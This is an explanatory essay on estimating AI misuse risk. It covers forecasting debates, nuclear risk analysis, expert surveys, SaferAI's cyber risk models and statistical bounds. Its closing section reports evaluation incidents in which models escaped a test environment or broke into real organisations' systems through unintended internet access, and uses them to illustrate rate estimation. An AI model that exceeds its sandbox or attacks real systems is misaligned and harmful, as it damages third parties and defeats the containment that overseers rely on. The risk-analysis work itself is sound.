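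A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because exaggerating rare risks barely affects a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet under a common scoring rule it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the other was better. Under the same rule, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is unlimited, so a cautious forecaster has reason to choose a high figure.

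The two authors limit their claim to extinction forecasts in public policy, where a government has to justify restrictions to the people they burden. They accept that forecasts may help companies, and they favour forecasting AI milestones. They also treat the lack of comparable cases as a matter of degree. Hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, so an analyst estimating the invented power cut has a few precedents, as well as considerable evidence about how engineers restore supply. The argument is much weaker against a twelve-month estimate for that scenario than against a forecast of extinction by 2100. A developer that cites the argument to avoid estimating fraud losses is misusing it.

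### What a developer means by "low"

A common reply is that a developer who writes "low" is still making an estimate. Suppose a safeguard costing €1 million would halve the chance of the power cut, and the developer declines to buy it because it considers the risk low. Average damage was €57 million. Counting only money, the safeguard is worth its price if the chance of an attack is above about 3.5%, because half of 3.5% of €57 million is about €1 million. The developer is acting as if the chance is lower, and a reader who knew this could ask why.

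The reply does not cover a company that ignores losses to the public. Such a company would decline the safeguard at almost any probability, so its decision might show only how little it values those losses, not how likely it thinks they are. Some decisions also don't need an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense over a wide range of probabilities and would help even if the risk were negligible. If the safeguard cost €10,000, the developer could buy it without settling whether the chance of harm was 0.1% or 10%. Such an option is harder to find when a developer is deciding whether to release a model at all.

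Narayanan and Kapoor make a probability judgement of their own when they write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. One commenter on the essay asked how they could make that judgement if forecasts of existential risk were so unreliable.

Critics also worry about false precision. A reader who sees "2%" may assume that someone measured it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that officials turn such figures back into vague impressions. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, which bewildered experts. These are good reasons to give a range and explain its source, or to report separately how far the evidence supports a claim and how far it fails to rule the claim out. They are weaker reasons to use words instead of numbers, because readers can misunderstand "unlikely"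 too, and mistakes are easier to find in a precise statement. For example, a reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's account of its expert panel, noticed that it had reported the probability that a scenario would match reality best as if it were the probability that the scenario would happen. The institute said it would correct the error.

The worry about self-serving numbers is more serious. A company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate, and with so little data it can usually find defensible assumptions that give one. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outsiders and ask different people about different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor determines the overall estimate. But a company has the same reason to call a risk "low" as to estimate it at 0.1%, and if it published the assumptions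 behind its estimate, critics could at least challenge them. Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid numbers because honest ones would discourage investors and alarm policymakers, though they offer no direct evidence of that motive.

Anchoring, the pull of a figure that people have already seen, affects the specialists who supply the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that forecasters will start from published medians and adjust them slightly, so that later estimates converge without any new evidence. Wording also affects estimates. In one survey of the public, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the researchers changed how they asked the question. People who run elicitations can reduce anchoring by collecting first answers privately, but they can't make specialists forget well-known figures. If several developers report similar figures,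 a reviewer should ask whether each developer reached its figure independently.

### What happened in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators faced the same choice with almost no severe accidents to count. Until the mid-1960s, they argued in words that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a molten core in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was very improbable, which required an estimate of its probability.

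The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in 1975. Its team had no record of meltdowns to work from, so it used failure records for valves, pumps and switches. It drew event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial fault such as a burst pipe, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failed safety system to its possible causes. By combining the probabilities along these branches, the team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

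The commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the Lewis group endorsed the general method but said it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It also concluded that the study had greatly understated the margins of error on those probabilities. In January 1979 the commission said it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable.

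Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. Its ranking of causes was therefore useful even though its estimate of the total risk had lost official support.

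The accident cast doubt on the study's total estimate, a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year. American commercial reactors had operated for roughly 400 to 500 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied only a 2% to 2.5% chance of a core melt in that time. One accident can't show whether the study had underestimated the risk or the industry had been unlucky, but it fits the Lewis group's complaint that the margins of error were too narrow.

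Regulators kept the method but chose its uses more carefully. Plant operators had to write down assumptions they had previously left unstated, and reviewers could dispute each one. The commission adopted safety goals in the 1980s and uses a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. Koessler and colleagues point out that the commission uses its goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements. This is the precedent for their proposal to let risk thresholds shape the rules that companies then apply.

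One weakness of the precedent for AI is that the 1975 team could multiply the failure rates of parts, which a developer can't do for a model. A criminal group would also look for a way around the safety system, and a model might too, unlike a valve. Some steps of the power cut do resemble valve failures, because a distributor may have records of how often its staff detect intruders and how quickly its engineers restore supply. But there is no such record of how many groups would attempt the attack. A developer could put well-supported numbers on the steps with records and give a wide range for the number of groups. Readers should put more trust in the comparison between steps than in the final figure from multiplying them together.

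### Two expert panels with very different numbers

Two recent surveys seem to confirm that expert estimates of AI risk are arbitrary. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a panel of experts put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The highest figure, for dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%, about seventy times the other panel's estimate for 2030.

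Most of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The institute's panel was asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chance of such an event by 2050 as 62%. If one happens, the median chance that it comes by 2031 is 25%. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, which is close to the Delphi figures, as the table shows.

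| | Institute's panel, global catastrophe | Institute's panel, major harm event | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 10% of humanity dies | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or an intangible equivalent |
| Cause | AI of any kind | AI of any kind | Each of 24 kinds of AI risk, rated separately |
| Assumption about safeguards | None stated | None stated | No additional AI-specific safeguards |
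| Average used | Median | Median | Mean |
| Survey dates | May to June 2026 | May to June 2026 | September to November 2025 |
| Result | 0.3% by 2030 | About 16% by 2031 | At least 10% by late 2030 for 18 of the 24; highest 21.5% |

The remaining differences could push the Delphi figures up. A mean is sensitive to a few very high answers. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the mean is 9.9% and the median is 1%. Participants also assumed that nobody would introduce new safeguards against AI risks. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to assume practical, cost-effective ones, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%.

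The samples differ too. The Delphi participants were specialists in AI risk who rated only the kinds of risk they claimed to know, and each kind had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. But on the institute's panel, skilled forecasters put the chance of the smaller disaster by 2050 at 70%, above the experts' 62%.

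The $100 billion threshold can be read in different ways. The institute asked about a single event, but the Delphi participants may have counted losses that accumulate over years. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, though AI would cause only part of the losses. If the threshold covers cumulative losses, a 21% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks seems much less alarming than it sounds.

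Readers also can't simply combine the 18 figures. If each risk had a 10% chance and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because they never asked for a joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. Their categories also overlap, so one biological attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The earlier calculation for five attacks on infrastructure also assumed independence, and a developer that combines risks this way has to justify that assumption.

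So the panels don't contradict each other in the way the headline figures suggest, but experts within each panel still disagree. The Delphi participants differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the institute panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's forecasts also depend heavily on how fast AI develops. The median expert gave the global catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

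The institute has also collected forecasts from four AI models, with a median of 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. These forecasts only weakly support the human figures, because the models' training data may include earlier forecasts and the models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Surveys have produced estimates of both 0.3% and 21.5%, so a developer could quote the lower figure to reassure readers and a campaigner could quote the higher one to alarm them. Readers can detect this selection only if the disclosure defines the harm and states the period covered, the safeguards in place, and whether the figure is a mean or a median.

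## How to build a quantified estimate from incomplete data

Saeri and colleagues asked experts for the probability of a whole catastrophe. A developer can instead split a harm into smaller quantities, estimate those it can from records, and ask experts only about the rest. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a detailed version of this approach in six steps: choose scenarios, split each into factors, estimate the factors for a world without AI, pick test results relevant to each factor, ask experts how the factor would change as those results improve, and combine the answers by simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI also intends the method for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control,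 but has tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

### Choosing the scenarios

The team described each attack by its actor, target and type (or "vector"). It graded actors on a five-level scale, from hobbyists (OC1) to the most capable state operations (OC5), and took targets from official American and British lists of critical infrastructure. This gave 560 possible combinations, which the team cut to nine with advice from four security experts. It favoured attacks that have been common and that AI would plausibly help with, and dropped unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates.

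A developer also has to choose a unit of harm at this stage. The SaferAI team measured harm in US dollars for all nine scenarios, although it recognised that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people. A Californian developer that needs to know whether an attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people would have to estimate casualties separately.

An estimate covers only the scenarios a developer chooses to include, so the developer should list the scenarios it rejected and explain why. The fact that something has never happened is a reasonable ground for leaving it out of a twelve-month estimate of ordinary cybercrime, but a poor one in a document about catastrophes, because most of them have never happened.

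### Splitting a scenario into factors

For each scenario, the team calculates the expected yearly loss by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each successful attempt. It counts attackers and attempts separately because AI could draw in newcomers or let existing criminals work faster, and these two effects call for different responses.

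The probability of success usually has to be split further. The team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving through it. It counted a tactic as a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming the attacker has succeeded at the earlier ones. Multiplying these chances gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

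When an attacker can reach the same goal in two ways, its chance of success depends on whether it can try both. Suppose a phishing email has a 30% chance of getting it into a network and an unpatched server has a 20% chance. If the results are independent, an attacker that tries both gets in 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% of the time, while one that has to pick a single route gets in at most 30% of the time.

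Small improvements at every step can add up to a large overall improvement. An attack with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, works about 35% of the time. If AI raises each step to 95%, the attack works about 60% of the time. A developer that assessed each step separately might call each improvement minor.

Splitting a risk model into finer steps gives experts narrower questions and shows which steps matter most. But experts may imagine different versions of the same step, so their combined answer may not describe any attack that could really happen. More specific steps also make the model leave out more alternative routes. Extra detail can make a result look more accurate while making it more sensitive to guesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom doubted that the available data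 justify very detailed models.

There is a good case for also asking experts to estimate the total directly, because an expert who thinks about a whole year of attacks can allow for things that a product of factors misses, such as criminals copying a profitable attack and victims then spending more on defence. If experts agree about every step but give very different totals, they probably disagree with how the developer combined the steps, and the developer should report that disagreement.

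### Setting the baseline

The baseline is the value of each factor when attackers get no significant help from AI. For cyberattacks, the team drew on police and government reports, security companies' data, news coverage and case studies. A security expert reviewed each baseline. Much of the data covered the previous two or three years, which the team treated as effectively free of AI because models were then weak at hacking. In May 2024, for example, GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

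These sources have predictable gaps. Criminals rarely publicise their failures, victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, and nobody can report an attack they haven't noticed. A success rate calculated from public cases could therefore be far too high, because the failed attempts are missing from the denominator.

A developer should also define what counts as an "attempt" before collecting any data. In one of the nine scenarios, criminals steal passwords and sell them to other criminals. A single phishing campaign may consist of thousands of emails, so a developer that counts campaigns but uses the success rate of a single email will badly underestimate the number of thefts.

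To check whether reviewers were paying attention, the team sent one security expert twelve probabilities with rationales, three of which it had falsified. He objected to all three. This is reassuring about that reviewer, but it is a single trial, and an expert can spot planted errors without knowing the right values.

The baseline is also becoming harder to establish, because records of unaided attacks will disappear as criminals build AI into their ordinary work. Jackson and colleagues conclude that developers may then have to run uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a model. Loss of control has no AI-free baseline, so a developer has to estimate the total risk instead of an increase.

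### Linking test results to the factors

No direct data exist on how much a new model would raise the success rate of ransomware attacks, so the SaferAI team looked for "key risk indicators", measurements of an AI system that give indirect evidence about such factors. It reviewed two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition tasks, which SaferAI ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

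For each factor, the team picked the more relevant benchmark and chose five of its tasks, from easy to hard. It asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI and that a given task was the hardest the AI could solve more than nine times out of ten, and then to estimate the factor. Members of the team had earlier piloted this method with Cybench and a single factor.

The experts' answers link test results to risk. In a hypothetical example, an expert might put a criminal group's chance of success at 2% without AI, and at 2.2%, 2.5%, 3%, 4% and 6% as the AI masters each of the five tasks in turn. If a new model can solve the third task but not the fourth, the developer uses the 3% estimate. When a better model comes out, the developer can test it and find the new estimate without assembling the experts again.

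The experts' estimate for a harder benchmark task also serves as a forecast for future models, which an uplift study can't measure. But an uplift study measures something much closer to the factor, so a developer that has both should use the study to check the experts' answers for existing models.

Forecasters have used a similar approach for biological weapons. Murray and colleagues cite estimates by Righetti and by Halstead and Righetti, who start from a hypothetical study result, such as AI raising the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. They then estimate how much more likely this would make an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. Developers can use such an estimate to decide which result should worry them before anyone runs the study.

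### Asking the experts

The team followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a version of the Delphi method with a facilitated discussion. Each expert first makes estimates alone. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and revise their estimates privately, and the organisers combine the revised figures. The private first round limits anchoring, and the discussion can reveal that two people have understood the question differently.

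For each question, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. An expert might write "3%, no lower than 1%, no higher than 9%, and I'm 80% sure of that range". Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people asked for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow.

In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on one scenario, ransomware against small companies. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert faced 50 questions per round, although the team skipped factors whose baseline probability was already 85% or more. Skilled forecasters ran the discussion. The process can take up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, which helps explain why so few experts accepted.

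Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same value for all five levels of ability.

The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. So some experts allowed much more than others for the chance that they were wrong. The check measures agreement within the group, not accuracy, since all nine could be wrong.

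Because human experts are slow and expensive, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five security specialists with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the simulated ones. The simulated experts sometimes gave a more capable AI a lower value than a weaker one, which makes no sense when the stronger AI can do everything the weaker one can.

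Jackson and colleagues also point out that a developer would be using a language model to judge the danger of language models. If the estimating model shares the mistakes of the model being assessed, or tends to understate risks, the procedure would not reveal it. Simulated experts seem useful for finding badly worded questions and for making rough first estimates. A developer that publishes a figure based on them should say so next to the figure.

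### Combining the factors

The next step is to turn each expert's four figures into a probability distribution. For probabilities, the SaferAI team fits a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. For quantities, it uses the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. If the fitted values for yearly attempts were 50, 130 and 500, the mean would be about 178, well above the most likely value of 130.

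A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the products shows how uncertain the result is. In each repetition, the team takes all the factors from the same expert. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts with a 2% success rate and another expects 200 with 6%. Keeping each expert's figures together gives 2 or 12 successes, an average of 7. Mixing them at random gives an average of 6, because it ignores that the second expert's figures are both higher.

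The example below uses invented figures for a single type of ransomware attack. It combines attackers and attempts per attacker into one factor.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI model | 100 | 2% | $5 million | $10 million |
| With the AI model | 130 | 3% | $6 million | $23.4 million |
| Increase | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |

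The SaferAI team finds the main driver using Shapley values, which divide a joint result fairly among its causes. For a simple product, each factor's share is the logarithm of its increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. The higher success rate accounts for 48% of the uplift, the extra attempts for 31% and the greater damage for 21%. A safeguard that brought the success rate back to 2% would cut the expected loss to $15.6 million, so the developer might start with that safeguard.

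Suppose the 90% range for each of the three factors runs from one-third of its median to three times its median. If the factors are independent and lognormal, high values of one will often offset low values of another. Their uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of squares on a logarithmic scale, so the product is uncertain by a factor of exp(√3 × ln 3), or about 6.7, in either direction. If the factors always move together, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

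| | Factors independent | Factors move together |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range for the expected yearly loss | $3.5 million to $157 million | $0.9 million to $632 million |
| Mean | $46 million | $174 million |
| Chance that the expected loss exceeds $100 million | About 10% | About 23% |

The median is $23.4 million in both columns, but the mean nearly quadruples when the factors move together. A developer that published only the median would hide the effect of an assumption it may never have examined, namely whether the factors are independent. Research on one factor also helps less than one might hope, because even if the developer learned the exact number of attempts, the estimate that treats the factors as independent would still be uncertain by a factor of 4.7.

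The 2.3-fold increase may be more reliable than the dollar figures. If the true number of attempts is twice the estimate both with and without the model, the two losses double but their ratio stays the same. A developer may therefore be able to defend "roughly doubles the risk" when it can't defend "$23.4 million". Readers still need some idea of the dollar amount to judge the total risk.

These ranges reflect the developer's uncertainty about the long-run average, but not chance variation from year to year. Even if the factors were known exactly, 130 attempts with a 3% success rate would produce between one and seven successes in most years. At $6 million each, the loss in those years would range from $6 million to $42 million.

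An average can also hide a small chance of catastrophic damage. Average damage of $6 million per successful attack could mean that every such attack costs about $6 million, or that 999 in 1,000 cost $1 million and one costs $5 billion. In the second case, with 3.9 successes expected a year, the yearly chance of a $5 billion loss is about 0.4%. The SaferAI team acknowledges that its method probably underestimates such risks because it asks experts for average damage, and recommends modelling them separately. In a disclosure about catastrophic risk, that separate estimate may matter more than the main one.

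The SaferAI calculation also assumes that attackers can use the AI's full capabilities, unhindered by safeguards. A developer with effective safeguards can adjust for this, but should reduce only the risk the AI adds. If safeguards stop half of the attackers from getting the model's help, the extra $13.4 million falls to about $6.7 million. The baseline $10 million remains, because those attacks would happen without the model.

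### What the nine cyber models found

The team estimated losses for two levels of AI capability. The first was the best performance available in October 2025, when AI systems had solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was an AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. The table shows the direction of the change from the baseline for the October 2025 level.

| Attacker's level | Scenario | Who estimated the effect of AI | Expected loss |
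|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Simulated experts | Higher |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Simulated experts | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Simulated experts | Higher |
| OC3 | Overloading a company's services with traffic | Simulated experts | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Human and simulated experts | Higher |
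| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Simulated experts | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | Simulated experts | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | Simulated experts | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage by a leading state | Simulated experts | Lower |

Phishing showed the largest increase. The simulated experts reasoned that existing AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. In the large infrastructure scenario, the closest to the invented power cut, they thought AI could not yet help much with sophisticated attacks, but that an AI able to complete both benchmarks probably could. This matters to developers because the risk could rise sharply after a period in which better scores seemed to make little difference.

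No single factor explained the increases across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected criminals to run into limits such as a lack of infrastructure and the risk of arrest. The team found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped skilled or unskilled attackers more.

The two decreases are suspicious. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible, though such attackers could stop using the tools. The team also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the mean by removing high values. Suppose damage is lognormally distributed, with a median of $5 million and uncertainty of a factor of 10 either way. Its mean is $13.3 million. If an estimator keeps the median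 but narrows the uncertainty to a factor of 3, the mean falls to $6.2 million, and AI appears to cut the damage by more than half.

The team does not recommend using its exact figures for decisions. That seems right, since eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI. The study is more useful for showing that a developer can carry out the whole procedure and publish each assumption for others to dispute.

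### How estimates fail, and how to notice

**Missing scenarios.** Nine scenarios can't cover all cybercrime, and Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may effectively give only a lower bound on total risk. This makes the methods better suited to comparing safeguards than to showing that a model is safe. The result is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high.

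Two teams can check for missing scenarios by making separate lists. If one lists 12, the other lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists, they have found 16 between them. A method ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, which suggests that about four are still missing. People with similar training tend to think of the same scenarios, so the true total is probably higher. Little overlap between the lists would be a clear sign that the search is incomplete.

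The developer could then extend its estimate to all attacks of interest. If it thinks the ransomware scenario accounts for 40% to 80% of the losses from those attacks, the $23.4 million becomes a total of $29 million to $59 million. The 40% and 80% are guesses, so the developer should show this adjustment separately. If AI makes an attack possible for the first time, the developer can't use an uplift ratio because the baseline is zero. It has to estimate the number of attempts and the damage directly.

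The parts of an estimate can depend on each other in ways that are easy to miss. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection, so several steps of an attack may become easier at once. More criminals may then attempt the attack because it works more often. The SaferAI team makes each step conditional on the previous ones and on the benchmark results, but it does not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

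Modelling every link between factors is difficult. Jackson and colleagues note that five factors have ten possible pairs and ten factors have 45. Some of the same researchers have proposed a network that includes defences and represents more of these links, but it requires far more estimates. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions can require 1,024 probabilities. A simpler check is to run the simulation twice, once with independent factors and once with factors that move together. If the two runs lead to different decisions, the developer needs to study the dependence before relying on the result.

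In the SaferAI study, each factor depended on one benchmark, either Cybench or BountyBench. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to phishing. Human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench than with Cybench. This could mean that BountyBench is more relevant, or only that its five chosen tasks covered a wider range of difficulty. A developer could give a second group of experts different evidence about the same AI, such as results from a simulated company network. If their estimates differ greatly from the first group's, the result depends heavily on the choice of test.

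The finished baseline can also anchor the experts who review it. Asking a few of them for their own figure before they see the baseline would show how strong this effect is.

**Out-of-date models.** An estimate from October 2025 describes the AI and the criminals of that time. New benchmark results can update part of it, but once an AI solves every task, the benchmark can't distinguish it from a more capable one. Attackers and defenders also change their methods. The SaferAI team cites Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to both steal and lock victims' files but now increasingly just steals them.

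Workshop participants generally preferred to update a risk model when the evidence changes, instead of relying only on a fixed schedule. Reasons for an update would include a much more capable AI, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result. Updating is easier if the developer lists its assumptions, with the evidence for each and the observation that would overturn it. For example, the developer would need to revisit the assumption that fewer than 50 groups can carry out an attack if police identified 40 such groups in one year.

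Developers can't check a model of catastrophic AI risk against past cases because there haven't been any, and even for ordinary crime the evidence builds up slowly. In the worked example, a year with two or fewer successful attacks would occur about 68% of the time without the AI's help and 25% of the time with it. One such year is therefore weak evidence that the developer overestimated the uplift, but several in a row would be hard to explain if the estimate were right.

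Developers can test parts of a risk model by comparing its estimates with the results of uplift studies before adding those results to it, as Jackson and colleagues suggest. If experts predicted that an AI would raise novices' success at one step from 20% to 30%, and a trial finds a rise to 60%, their estimates for similar steps also need revision. The workshop's participants also favoured building several risk models with different assumptions. If the models give different total losses but the same safeguard ranks first in all of them, the developer has a good reason to adopt that safeguard while still refining the total.

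## How to give bounds and ranges when a full estimate is not possible

A simulation like SaferAI's needs a baseline, willing experts and up to a month of work for each scenario. Developers will often lack at least one of these, but they can still publish a partial estimate. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels of treating uncertainty, from naming a hazard to drawing a family of risk curves. A risk curve shows how likely the loss is to exceed each possible amount. The table applies the levels to the invented power cut, using the ranges given earlier.

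| Level | What the analyst gives | For the power cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A named hazard | A criminal group could use the model to cut off a region's power |
| 1 | A worst case | The power stays off for two weeks in winter and hospitals run out of fuel |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | Probability up to 8% in twelve months, damage up to €160 million |
| 3 | A best estimate | Probability 2%, damage €40 million |
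| 4 | One risk curve | Almost 3% chance of losing more than €10 million, 0.4% chance of losing more than €100 million |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | The chance of losing more than €100 million is between 0.07% and 1.1%, depending on how likely an attack really is |

Each level takes more work than the one before, so a developer can stop once further analysis would no longer change its decision. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, accepts a judgement in words when the right response seems obvious or an emergency leaves no time for more. She considers words inadequate for comparing risks or accounting for failures that tend to happen together. She also wants anyone who ignores a rare but grave event to do so explicitly, so a developer that stops at level 0 should say so and explain why.

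Stating the level also helps readers compare disclosures. *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, a Swedish dissertation from 2002, describes a review of about twenty risk reports on subjects such as land use and dangerous goods. The reports varied so much in their methods and assumptions that decision-makers would have had difficulty comparing them.

Levels 1 and 2 need little data, but a worst case has no natural limit, since someone can always imagine a longer power cut. Upper bounds also grow quickly when an analyst multiplies them. In the earlier ransomware example, multiplying the upper limits of the three factors gives a loss 27 times the median. If the factors are independent, there is only about a 1-in-450 chance that the true loss is higher, so "plausible upper bound" would be a poor name for this figure.

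The four methods below give readers more than a worst case, but less than a full risk curve.

### Bounds from counts

Suppose a developer runs 300 trials and never sees a certain dangerous behaviour. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the developer can give 1% as a 95% upper bound. For any large number of clean trials *n*, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

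The developer can then say that a rate above 1% would probably have shown up, but not that the behaviour is absent, or even that it would be rare in a popular product, because a 1% rate would produce 10,000 events in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials in which the behaviour never occurred.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are 30 prompts run ten times each, and the model always reacts to a given prompt in the same way, the developer has in effect run 30 trials and the bound is almost 10%. The calculation further assumes that graders recognise every dangerous behaviour. If they recognise only half, the 300 trials count as 150 and the bound doubles to 2%. Finally, the bound applies only to uses that resemble the trials, and a criminal's use may not resemble them.

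A clean record can make people careless. Paté-Cornell gives the example of BP's 2010 accident in the Gulf of Mexico, which followed several near misses. The crew hoped the well wouldn't fail catastrophically while they were in charge because it hadn't done so yet. A developer that has seen no harm should therefore count near misses too, such as a model that obtains a password it shouldn't have but doesn't use it.

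### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which models broke into the systems of real organisations. In each, the model was supposed to attack a fictional target to find a piece of secret information. Its prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

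Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000 runs. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% interval for a count of three is 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing by the number of runs gives 0.4 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000 runs.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The company found it in a set of transcripts that its July search had missed and that "also turned out to have internet access". This wording suggests, but doesn't establish, that the set was separate from the 141,006 runs, and the introduction to the September report doesn't give the set's size. A drafter therefore shouldn't just change the count from three to four and keep 141,006 as the denominator. The table shows how much the choice of count and denominator matters.

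| What the drafter counts | Count | Denominator | Rate per 100,000 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the July review | 3 | 141,006 runs | 2.1 (0.4 to 6.2) |
| Runs involved in those incidents | 6 | 141,006 runs | 4.3 (1.6 to 9.3) |
| Incidents, if the fourth belonged to the same set | 4 | 141,006 runs | 2.8 (0.8 to 7.3) |
| Incidents in a wider search in September | 4 | 481 million transcripts | 0.0008 (0.0002 to 0.002) |

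The interval in the second row is too narrow. Four of the six runs were repeats of one evaluation and attacked the same company, so they aren't independent evidence.

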